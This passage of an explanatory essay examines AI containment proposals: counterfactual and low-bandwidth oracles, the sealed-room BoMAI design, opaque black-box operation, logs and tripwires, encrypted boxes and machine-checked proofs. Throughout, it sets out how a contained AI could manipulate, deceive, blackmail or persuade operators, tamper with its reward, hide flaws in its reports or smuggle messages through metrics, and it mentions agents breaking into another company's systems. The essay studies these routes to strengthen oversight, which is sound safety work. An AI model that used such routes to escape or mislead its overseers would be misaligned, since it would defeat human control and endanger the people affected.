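The counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6. Once people read this forecast, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A forecast *o* that stayed correct after publication would have to satisfy *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose 10.5, which would be correct only because publishing it raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

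Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 such companies. Without a forecast, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on published forecasts. Under the example's rules, a correct counterfactual forecast of *p* produces a profit of 1.3*p*, so it misses by 0.3*p*. Averaged equally over the 26 companies, the squared error should be about 19, which is a typical miss of 4.4. The experiment illustrates this loss of accuracy but doesn't test safety, because the network had no dangerous output available.

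The alternative, rewarding accuracy after publication, has worse problems than a missed profit figure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. If the newspaper printed a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would then match the forecast. Under the usual scoring rules, 10% and 90% earn the same expected score, so the reward gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, at which the bank would probably survive. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the highest-scoring forecast usually differs from the probability that results from publishing it, because a forecaster can gain more by making the outcome easier to predict than it loses by misreporting its belief. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points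 were common.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, also objects to the counterfactual approach. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they never learn it describes the wrong world. This objection is fair for the company example but weaker when the operators want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the prediction to help them prevent the predicted event. If they ask whether a dam will burst, the most useful answer describes what will happen if nobody hears the warning and repairs the dam.

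Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed mathematical rule, so that it can't choose among several self-fulfilling answers. For simple questions about probability, and under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the range is the value expected when the oracle gives no information, and the other is a self-fulfilling value. If the same rule carried over to the company's profit, the range would be 6 to 10.5. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting either number alone, but less useful to an investor.

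Another option is to make the forecast conditional on what people do, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures under several pollution scenarios. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid the problem of forecasts changing the outcomes they predict. The bank's forecaster could give one probability of collapse if depositors stay calm and another if they withdraw their money. The reader must then work out which condition will hold.

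### What the designs take for granted

In an erasure, a machine reads the answer, and the proof assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the machine. This assumption is far more plausible for a program that subtracts one number from another than for a person, and experts can check every line of such a program. But the program runs on a physical computer, and an oracle able to tamper with the stored score could give itself a perfect one. Critics therefore argue that the design moves the containment problem from the operator to the scorer. The design is still an improvement, because the oracle can't use flattery to influence the program, but developers still depend on the barrier around the hardware.

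People must also not get the erased answer from another source. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expects them to, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Competing developers could cause the same problem unintentionally. If two companies run similar oracles and each independently erases 1 in 100 answers, both answers to the same question will be erased only about once in 10,000 questions. In nearly all of its scored episodes, each oracle would therefore be forecasting a world influenced by the other.

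Both designs, like the sealed-room designs, need an oracle that cares only about the current episode. If a counterfactual oracle also cares about later rewards, release becomes valuable again, because a free system could secure high scores in future. The design removes a motive for writing *e* but not the ability to write it, so an oracle with some other reason to escape could still show its operator a persuasive letter.

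Developers who train a neural network can't stipulate its goal, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did for their oracle. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) translated the design into machine learning terms, where an erasure means that the developers have selected that episode for training. Standard training adjusts the network to reduce its error on the selected episode and doesn't directly encourage it to plan for later ones. In the discussion that followed, commenters pointed out that a network might still learn a goal that extends to later episodes, for example because a broader goal is simpler to learn. Such a network could behave just like the intended system throughout training.

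*Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that a trained oracle could learn to forecast either the world as it will actually develop, including the effects of its own forecast, or the world as it would develop without that forecast. On old data the two are identical, because nobody had read the oracle's forecasts. Random erasures help to separate them, since an oracle that allowed for its own influence would score badly whenever its forecast was erased. Paul Christiano's post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the same idea as labelling a random subset of live cases, chosen after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well only on those.

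This protection makes training slow. If 1 in 100 answers is erased, the oracle learns from only one question in every 100. If that question is about profits in three months' time, the oracle can't learn from it until the three months have passed. Erasing answers more often would speed up training, but the operators would be able to read fewer of them.

The low-bandwidth oracle relies on the doubtful assumption that somebody knows which messages are safe. Operators can read through every possible message when messages are very short, but the list grows too quickly for this to stay practical. At one message per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 36 days to read every 20-bit message and about a century to read every 30-bit one. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. For longer messages, the operators have to trust their estimate of *K*, and there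 is no established way to measure it. *K* also depends on what the reader plans to do with the message, since even a one-bit answer, such as a false "yes" about a reactor's safety, can do harm if the reader acts on it.

Finally, a person or system must be able to check the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The counterfactual oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure and feeds the result to the scorer. The operators must therefore pay for trials of treatments they have no advice about. Open-ended requests, such as "How should we cure this disease?", are even harder to check, because an automatic system would have to carry out the plan to score it.

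Mathematics suits oracles much better. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, so self-fulfilling answers aren't a concern. Sarma and Hay describe interactive theorem provers, programs that require every step of a proof to follow strictly from a set of axioms so that a computer can verify it. An operator could write down a conjecture, have such a program check the oracle's proof, and read only the verdict. She would learn something valuable from one bit without seeing anything the oracle wrote. But Sarma and Hay also warn that a larger AI could exploit flaws in mathematical software to manipulate its users, particularly through answers that are hard to verify.

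### Language models trained in today's ways

The first stage of training a language model looks rather like a counterfactual oracle. The model predicts the next piece of a text and receives a score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the standard score is a proper scoring rule. People wrote the text beforehand, so no prediction can change it. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that a simple sequence predictor can take the counterfactual approach even without a reward function.

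*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, though its text often looks goal-directed because it imitates people, who have goals. Developers can also easily give the model goals of its own through further training or the software they build around it.

Developers usually do train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, observe that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators. This is nearly the reverse of the counterfactual design, since an answer can earn a reward only if a person has read it or a model of people's preferences has scored it. An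 AI trained this way has a reason to influence its readers even if it has no interest in escaping.

Chatbots fail most of the other conditions too. They can write thousands of words instead of choosing from a checked list, and each reply in a conversation can build on earlier ones. Many questions people ask them have no result that a machine could later measure. Training on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics, comes closer to the automatic scorer. But the fact that a general chatbot only answers questions isn't enough to make the safety argument for either oracle design apply to it.

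Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which their Scientist AI would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would be fixed, and most of the text would be presented as claims that someone made. It would never be rewarded for the effects of its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a hostile oracle and try to leave it nothing to gain, whereas this project tries to train a predictor that never develops preferences about the world. Some answers could still be self-fulfilling, so the software around the predictor would choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. A separate check would withhold answers that the predictor estimates are too likely to cause harm.

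Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

If all possible predictors are grouped into bands by their training scores, *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. As an illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them, but they have not measured either in a working system. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Fornasiere and colleagues, whose approach involves asking the predictor what would happen if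 it gave various answers, say that getting accurate replies is still an open problem.

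## Sealing the operator in a room with the AI

The oracle designs either keep dangerous messages away from the operator or leave the AI nothing to gain by sending them. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter instead let the operator read everything but keep her in a sealed room until the AI's reward is final. By the time she can affect the outside world, the AI has no more reward to gain from influencing her.

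The design is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means the AI acts only to maximize its reward in the current episode. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) offered cash prizes for criticism of an early version of the paper, which was published in 2020. Most of the objections below come from the long debate that followed the offer.

BoMAI addresses a problem with reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose actions that bring it reward. People may reward the AI for finishing tasks, but a capable enough AI could get more reward by seizing control of whatever delivers it and stopping people from interfering. So the AI would have a reason to seek power over the outside world, whatever its task was.

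### One episode

An episode runs like this:

1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. The AI prints a text of limited length on a screen.
3. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
4. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, unless the operator presses the button that opens the door.
5. If she presses it early, the computer first fills every remaining step with a blank reply and a reward of 0. Only then does the door open.
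6. The operator leaves and can use what she has read. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the AI earns a reward of 0.8 for each step of honest work. If it works honestly throughout, it earns 10 × 0.8 = 8.0. If it instead persuades the operator to leave after step four and connect it to the internet, it earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the first four steps and zero for each of the remaining six. Nothing she does outside can raise that total, so the AI earns 4.8 less by escaping.

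The design removes the AI's motive to act outside the room, but the AI can still increase its reward by manipulating the operator inside. If it can flatter or deceive her into giving full marks from the start, it earns 10. If the manipulation takes two steps to work, the AI still earns 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 1 = 9.6.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept this, writing that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. For simpler tasks, a program could replace her.

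### Motive and ability

Most containment methods are meant to remove an AI's ability to do harm, whatever its goals. BoMAI's room does this only while the door is shut. Once the door opens, an operator whom the AI has persuaded can carry out any instruction she remembers, so safety depends on the AI having had no reason to give her one.

Three features of the design remove that reason, and the example shows what happens when each is missing. If the AI also cared about later episodes, an escape that led to 100 further steps at full reward would be worth 103.2. If rewards continued after the door opened, the AI could send the operator out to rig the last six steps and earn 3.2 + 6 = 9.2. If the room were imperfectly sealed, the AI could recruit an accomplice during the episode to rig those steps, also for 9.2. All three totals are higher than the 8.0 for honest work.

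BoMAI's lack of motive to escape depends on the box, which keeps any influence the AI has on the outside world from returning in time to affect its reward. One commenter in the 2019 debate instead treated the two safeguards as alternatives, arguing that either a secure box or an AI with no motive to escape would be enough on its own.

Another comment was that the real protection is the operator's weakness. If the AI can get full reward by flattering the operator, it has no need to try anything harder, so an incorruptible operator might drive it to attack the box. Cohen disagreed, because if the box is secure, no plan involving the outside world can raise the reward, however strict the operator is. He conceded that if the box is not secure, the design isn't either. BoMAI therefore depends more on the security of its box than the word "unambitious" suggests.

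### What the AI has to learn

The argument so far describes the real room, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, which it has to learn. It considers an enormous collection of *world-models*, programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards for any sequence of actions. Each program starts with a weight, called its prior, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the program with the most weight and plans the actions that should earn the most reward if that program is right.

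In some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead. This is safer than letting the AI explore by itself, since it might try a catastrophic action just to find out whether that action brings reward. BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of a mentor episode falls towards zero over time. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its collection includes a correct model of the world and of the mentor.

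Accurate predictions don't guarantee safe plans. Two programs could both have predicted every reward correctly, even if the reward is the number the operator types in one program and the number in the computer's memory after she has left in the other. The two numbers have always matched because nobody has tampered with the memory, so there is no way to tell from past episodes which program is right.

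The programs nevertheless lead to different plans. If the second is correct, the AI might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that ends with someone overwriting the memory. A correct causal diagram of the room would show that outside events can't affect the reward the operator gives during the episode. But BoMAI plans with its world-model, which may not match the diagram. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter conclude that a diagram with good properties doesn't by itself ensure good behaviour.

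Their solution is to give the second kind of program a lower prior. Every program works in two phases. Between episodes it has unlimited memory, so it can work out everything that has happened in the world. During an episode, while it is turning actions into predicted rewards, it has only ℓ cells of working memory. Its prior is

*w* ∝ β^ℓ, with 0 < β < 1.

Each extra memory cell a program uses multiplies its prior by β. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode needs to model only the room. A program whose rewards depend on what the operator does later must also compute those outside events to predict the reward, which should take more memory.

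Suppose the first program needs 100 cells, the second needs 110, and they are otherwise equal. If β is 1/2, the first starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight. If β is 1/10, it starts with ten billion times as much. As long as both predict equally well, evidence doesn't change that ratio.

### The assumption and the theorem

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode match some real quantity that doesn't depend on how the AI's actions in that episode affect the outside world. The number the operator types is such a quantity. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true world-model.

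Under this assumption they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model) = 1.

The proof combines three facts. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate. If β is small enough, BoMAI very probably stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one. By the assumption, an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one is benign.

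The evidence for the assumption is thin. The authors looked at ten control tasks from a public leaderboard and took the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. For a pendulum, described by 3 numbers, the network's widest layer had 8 neurons. For a two-legged walker, described by 24 numbers, the widest layer had 400, and for the same walker on a harder course it had 1,600. This fits the idea that larger environments need more memory, but the walker results show that difficulty matters too. These networks also controlled bodies, whereas BoMAI's programs predict a world. The authors don't claim to settle the matter. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data on that.

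David Krueger won a prize in the 2019 debate for raising a possible exception. An operator thinks about the outside world while she is in the room, so a program that predicts her well may already contain a rough model of it. A dangerous world-model could reuse that rough model with little extra computation. Cohen replied that the operator wouldn't imagine everything the program needs to know about how one episode affects the next. They were discussing an earlier assumption about computing time, but the same doubt applies to memory.

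### What "asymptotically" leaves unproved

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI eventually stops planning with dangerous models, but gives no estimate of when. BoMAI could plan with one in episode 5 and again in episode 5 million, and the theorem would still hold. An operator therefore can't use it to determine whether tomorrow's episode is safe. When a commenter asked for a bound on the waiting time, Cohen had none.

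The theorem also doesn't give a value for β. In the proof, the probability of failure is below 1/*c* if the true model starts with more than *c* times the combined weight of all models that need more memory. Suppose the true program would have one billionth of the prior if memory didn't count, and the developers want a failure probability below one in a million. Then β must be below roughly 10⁻⁹ / 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵. A penalty this strong would also slow learning. If a better model needed one more cell, BoMAI would adopt it only after the evidence favoured it by a factor of 10¹⁵. A program that describes the real world would probably have a far smaller share of the prior than one billionth, so β would have to be smaller still.

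Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter expect BoMAI to be safe well before the limit. The mentor can show it early on that opening the door ends the reward, and it should learn this long before it has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They call this argument "hand-waving". The argument is plausible for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but a language model trained on human writing would have a great deal of information about the outside world before its first episode.

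Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that safety in the limit is easier to get than it looks if nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. Whenever a false model leads BoMAI to try something, the model's prediction fails and the model loses weight, so such models can cause trouble only a finite number of times, even without a memory penalty. But one of those times could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cohen answered that he had looked for a proof that didn't depend on the AI learning from dangerous mistakes. The memory penalty serves that purpose, but the theorem doesn't prove that it works in the early episodes.

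Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for pointing out a risk from programs in BoMAI's collection that simulate entire universes, some with intelligent inhabitants. Those inhabitants might predict the operator accurately for a long time so that BoMAI came to rely on their program, and then mislead BoMAI. A program for a simple universe could also be shorter than a direct description of a good predictor, which mattered because the first version of BoMAI favoured short programs.

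That version also penalized slow programs, but Christiano pointed out that a program could avoid the penalty by doing its slow work in advance. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that scheming models would dominate at about one in five. He later replaced the prior with the memory penalty and dropped the first design's "amnesia antechamber". The new penalty applies only during episodes, so a simulated civilization could still plan between them. If the assumption holds and β is small enough, such a program would very probably lose its influence eventually.

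### The room

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio waves, surrounds the whole structure. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see its screen but can't reach the hardware, and she types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises while the door is locked, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with her inside. The authors consider this less risky for her than coal mining, and estimate that a nation or a large company could afford the room.

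The designers considered neutrinos, which pass through almost anything, and noted that a person blocks only about one every few years. One critic called the design thorough but still wouldn't trust it with a superintelligent AI, which might know physics that its builders don't. Cohen replied that a proof based on well-supported physical assumptions is still useful. The critic's worry seems fair for the most powerful systems, but for weaker ones, a construction mistake is probably a greater danger than undiscovered physics.

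### Persuasion behind the closed door

BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, but they need to be correct only as far as the operator can detect errors. Christiano described BoMAI's answers as "answers that look good to a human". The authors reply that people can survive a wrong answer and learn from it. A cancer researcher could take a proposal out of the room, test it, and return better informed. She could then ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

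Dai objected that the counter-argument would also be designed to sound good, so the operator would need a reply to it, and then a reply to that. With three possible replies at each of ten stages, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines of argument. Cohen hoped that a practised operator would get better at dismissing bad arguments, which would make honest reasoning the easiest way to convince her. Dai thought the operator might just as easily meet one misleading argument after another. Testing proposals outside the room seems the stronger part of the authors' reply, but it is slow and works only when a failed test does little harm.

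For some questions, the reward favours a false answer even when the operator could recognize the truth. Dai gave the example of a person who describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If the AI truthfully says yes, she leaves and the remaining rewards are zero. In the ten-step example, telling her the truth at step four would earn 3.2, while falsely reassuring her could earn 8.0. Cohen admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in writing that BoMAI would do whatever task people wanted, since it can do only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving.

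A commenter suggested partly fixing this by letting the operator enter one reward for the whole episode whenever she is ready. The patient could then reward the warning and go straight to hospital, but she would still have to judge the advice before a doctor had examined her.

The AI could also blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless she gives it the highest score. It would have no reason to call off the threat once she did, since it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter answer that it can affect the outside world only through her, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing when she leaves. That makes the threat much less credible. But doing nothing also means not using anything else she learned in the episode, so each threat could waste the work done in that episode.

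The AI might also cause harm without aiming to, which is a harder problem. To win high marks, it might convert the operator to a worldview in which it deserves high marks, and she might then spread that worldview outside the room. Dai worried about extremely persuasive bad ideas that could damage humanity's long-term future. He thought that if the episodes and answers were long enough, there was a more than 90% chance that the AI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it.

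Cohen thought a catastrophe of this kind was unlikely because the AI would choose its words for their effect on the reward, so any worldwide effect would be an accident. Most people who are unusually devoted to something can't take over the world, and the AI would have no reason to teach the operator how. He compared the remaining uncertainty to the fear that the first nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He also suggested dividing the room and having a second person watch the operator for signs of manipulation. That person could end the episode.

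Cohen proposed adjusting the design and trying again if that failed. Dai replied that blocking one form of manipulation after another gives the AI more chances to find a catastrophic one. They didn't settle this. Cohen's argument is a good reason to expect less harm from this AI than from one that plans to do damage, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the harm the AI could cause by accident.

### Whether anyone could use it

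Christiano also doubted that BoMAI could compete, because someone relying on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people who have less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter expected owners to come under pressure to remove the safeguards. Cohen replied that owners who believed the safeguards prevented human extinction would keep them, and that BoMAI doesn't add to the pressure. This reply doesn't help much if a competitor disagrees about the danger.

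Nobody can build BoMAI as specified. Its collection of programs must include a correct model of the world, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It also compares every possible sequence of actions. With only two choices per step, a 40-step episode has 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion. One commenter bet that a group with as many people as there are sequences would do at least as well as BoMAI. Cohen answered that faster planning methods could replace the exhaustive search, but that developers would need to check whether each replacement preserved the safety argument.

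The authors call the design "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, an exhaustive game-playing method that preceded AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. They hope developers can later add the design's safety features to practical systems. The door rule would be easy to copy, but it would suit an AI that writes research proposals much better than one that must work online all day to be useful.

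Copying the myopia is harder, because developers can't stipulate a trained network's goal the way they can for the oracles. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which suggests that a system concerned only with the present wouldn't deceive its trainers. But training may not produce such a system. A network that learned by imitating people, for instance, could pick up their long-term aims. If such a network persuaded an operator to help it, the room would keep her from acting on its behalf only until the episode ended.

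### Later versions

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, published by the same authors in 2021, keeps the theorem and the assumption but changes the prior. A program can store information in its internal states as well as in its memory cells, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one extra cell. The new measure of memory is therefore ℓ + log₂ *S*, where ℓ is the number of cells and *S* is the number of states. A program with 100 cells and 1,024 states now counts as using 110 cells.

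The paper also describes two variants meant to produce correct answers as well as convincing ones. In one, two AIs debate a yes-or-no question inside the room, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. Each is meant to expose the other's false arguments. Cohen and Dai discussed a similar idea in 2019. Dai pointed out that a losing debater could tell the judge to stop reading because its opponent was about to take over her mind. Cohen suggested that she should stop reading and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Under that rule, a debater that really was manipulating her would still win 75% of the time after being caught. Cohen then proposed making the accuser rebut its opponent's arguments instead, which helps only if manipulation is easier to expose than to carry out.

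The other variant rewards the AI for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, she states the probability of some event, and a record later shows whether it happened. The AI tries to maximize the expected logarithm of the probability she gives to the actual result. A forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 either way. The AI treats the record as something its actions can't change, so it has no reason to rig the events. This variant still needs the sealed room, because otherwise the AI could gain by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

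The lead author has since explored other approaches. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, list myopia as one of five ways to stop an AI from tampering with its reward, and discuss their "biggest concerns" with all five. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an AI that needs no sealed room. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very bad reward of −*L*. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little reason to risk −*L* on an unfamiliar plan that could improve its reward only slightly.

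Suppose *L* is 100 and familiar behaviour earns 0.9 on average. A new plan with a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning −100 has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the AI sticks with familiar behaviour. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also lets mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them, but does this less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the AI eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time.

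Their safety guarantee holds from the start, whereas BoMAI's begins only after some unknown episode. If a short enough program can recognize an event, the AI's own planning never causes that event before a mentor has. But the design is a mathematical ideal, and it relies on the mentors for safety instead of the sealed room. Once a mentor has caused a harmful event, even by mistake, the guarantee no longer stops the AI from causing it too.

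## What operators cannot check when the AI is opaque to them

BoMAI's operator reads everything the AI writes, so she needs a sealed room. In a black-box design, the operators avoid that exposure by reading little or nothing. This makes the AI's work much harder to check, because the text that could mislead them is also where they would notice a mistake, a lie or an early sign of danger.

### Reviewing one program

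Suppose a hospital has bought a program for an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The pump must never give more than 10 milligrams in any hour. The hospital asks a contained AI to look for dangerous flaws in the program.

An operator with full output gets a list of flaws, the AI's written reasoning and a record of what it did. She can test each reported flaw by running the program on the inputs that trigger it. She may also notice things the AI didn't report. If the review concludes that no single dose exceeds 10 milligrams, the AI has misread the limit, which applies to the total dose in an hour. If the reasoning mentions a flaw that the list leaves out, the AI may be hiding it. If the AI has been opening files that have nothing to do with pumps, she has a reason to stop the run. But she is reading pages of prose from a system she doesn't trust, and it could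 talk her into a harmful change to the program.

Suppose the AI may only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the program is safe. If it answers "no", the operator can send the program back, but she can't tell the supplier what to fix. If it answers "yes", she has nothing to check, and the answer could have come from an honest review, a misread limit or a hidden flaw.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one program in ten has a dangerous flaw, and an honest AI judges 95% of programs correctly, whether or not they are flawed. After a "yes", the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If there is also a 5% chance that the AI says "yes" whatever it finds, that chance is about 1.1%. Doubt about the AI's honesty nearly doubles the remaining risk, and a "yes" does nothing to reduce that doubt.

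If an AI gave correct verdicts on 100 programs with known flaws, its error rate on similar programs would probably be below 3%, but it could still be waiting to mislead the hospital once.

If the operator gets no output, she still has the program but no review of it. She can't tell whether the AI found a fatal flaw or did nothing.

*The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledges that an AI limited to a few multiple-choice answers would be much harder to develop and study. Its developers would have little evidence about whether to loosen or tighten the limits. They could also miss a warning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that if a monitor reading its agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

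### Logs, metrics and debuggers

Operators who monitor an AI through technical records instead of reading its prose are still receiving its output. These records include logs of what the system did, metrics such as test scores, and readings from debuggers, which are tools for inspecting a program's state while it runs. The AI's behaviour determines what the records contain, and people act on them, which is why *The AGI Containment Problem* urges caution even with logs and metrics. For example, a developer who releases a model because its test scores look good has acted on the model's output, even if they never read any text it wrote.

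The paper also calls for accurate records. The AI should have no direct control over its log files, and a debugger should show the computation that took place, not a version the AI has chosen to display. Developers should be able to repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result, so they can study odd behaviour more closely. Ordinary debuggers may not meet this standard, because their designers didn't expect the program being inspected to be hostile.

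Even an accurate record can be unsafe to read, because a faithful log of the AI's reasoning includes any persuasive text in that reasoning. Reducing the log to numbers leaves less room for an argument, but numbers can still carry text over time. An hourly count between 0 and 1,023 can carry 10 bits, or 240 bits a day, which is enough for 30 characters at 8 bits each.

One partial solution is the tripwire, an automatic check that shuts the AI down if, for instance, the AI explores a part of the computer it has no reason to use. A tripwire works without anyone reading what the AI is doing, but it catches only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of.

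### Running the AI under encryption

Homomorphic encryption would make the AI as opaque to its operators as possible, hiding everything, including the logs. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* explains that doubling a number encrypted with an ordinary cipher and then decrypting the result produces gibberish. With a homomorphic cipher, arithmetic on the encrypted numbers has a predictable effect on the hidden ones.

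A toy scheme could encrypt 3 and 5 by adding a secret key, 740, to each. Someone without the key can add the results, 743 and 745, and the key-holder can subtract 740 twice from the total to get 8, the correct sum. This scheme can only add, and it isn't secure, since anybody can see that the two numbers differ by 2. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, hides the numbers properly and allows both addition and multiplication. Those two operations are enough to build any computation, including an AI.

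Paul Christiano proposed using it as a box in 2010. His aim was to get a safe AI out of an unsafe one:

1. The operators encrypt the unsafe AI and its data, and run it without decrypting anything.
2. The AI writes the code of a new AI, which also stays encrypted.
3. The operators destroy the first AI.
4. A checking program, running under the same encryption, tests whether the new AI is safe. The key-holder decrypts only its verdict, which is one bit.
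5. If the new AI passes, the operators run it under encryption and decrypt only its output. If it fails, they get nothing.

While the AI runs, everything the computer handles looks random to anyone without the key. If the AI's behaviour had an outside effect that someone could detect, that person could tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, and so would have broken the encryption. This unusually strong guarantee therefore covers heat and timing as well as messages, provided that the key is well away from the AI. It also depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that an AI had found a new attack on some lattice problems.

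Encryption hides the AI's workings and output from the technicians who run the hardware, so it doesn't matter how gullible they are. The AI can still read the data they supply, and the key-holder can still read anything she chooses to decrypt, which makes her a gatekeeper. In the version that Andrew Trask described in 2017, she can unlock single predictions or the whole AI, and whatever she unlocks can influence her.

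Christiano's version postpones this problem, since the key-holder at first sees only the checker's verdict. But people later read what the new AI produces, so their safety depends on the test in step 4, and nobody has a program that can certify an AI as safe. Operators also learn little from a failed test, because they can't tell whether the first AI wrote something dangerous or made a typing error.

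The extra computation is a further obstacle. *FHE can't save us*, a forum post, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation. On the same hardware, a month of training would take between 83 and 83,000 years. These figures are rough. The post's own example, a multiplication that takes about 9 seconds encrypted and nanoseconds unencrypted, implies a factor in the billions. The post suggests that several breakthroughs in algorithms and chips might reduce the factor to between 10 and 100.

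The post also warns that whoever holds the key to a very powerful AI would have a dangerous amount of power. Several parties could share the key, so that decryption requires, for example, five of seven to agree. They could also split the computation so that no party sees all of it, which by the post's estimate would multiply the overhead by about another 100. A commenter replied that splitting the computation could replace homomorphic encryption and would be several orders of magnitude faster. Some people still think encryption is worth pursuing despite the overhead. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* reports that its writer began learning the necessary mathematics and programming in September 2023.

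### Letting a program check the answer

Step 4 of Christiano's scheme replaces the human reader with a program, and this is useful even without encryption. It works best where an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 7,387 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 89 takes a single multiplication.

Machine-checked proofs are the strongest case, and they work for software as well as for pure mathematics. In the pump example, the operator could state as a theorem that the pump gives at most 10 milligrams in any hour, for every possible sequence of settings and button presses. A proof would cover all of these sequences, including those no one has tested. The AI would write the proof, and the operator would read only the theorem prover's verdict. That verdict is still one bit, but unlike the AI's own "yes",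 it doesn't depend on the AI's honesty.

Sarma and Hay wrote in 2017 that building such a proof was often harder than the most rigorous pure mathematics, so people mainly used the method for critical software and hardware. AI has since made these proofs much easier to build. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

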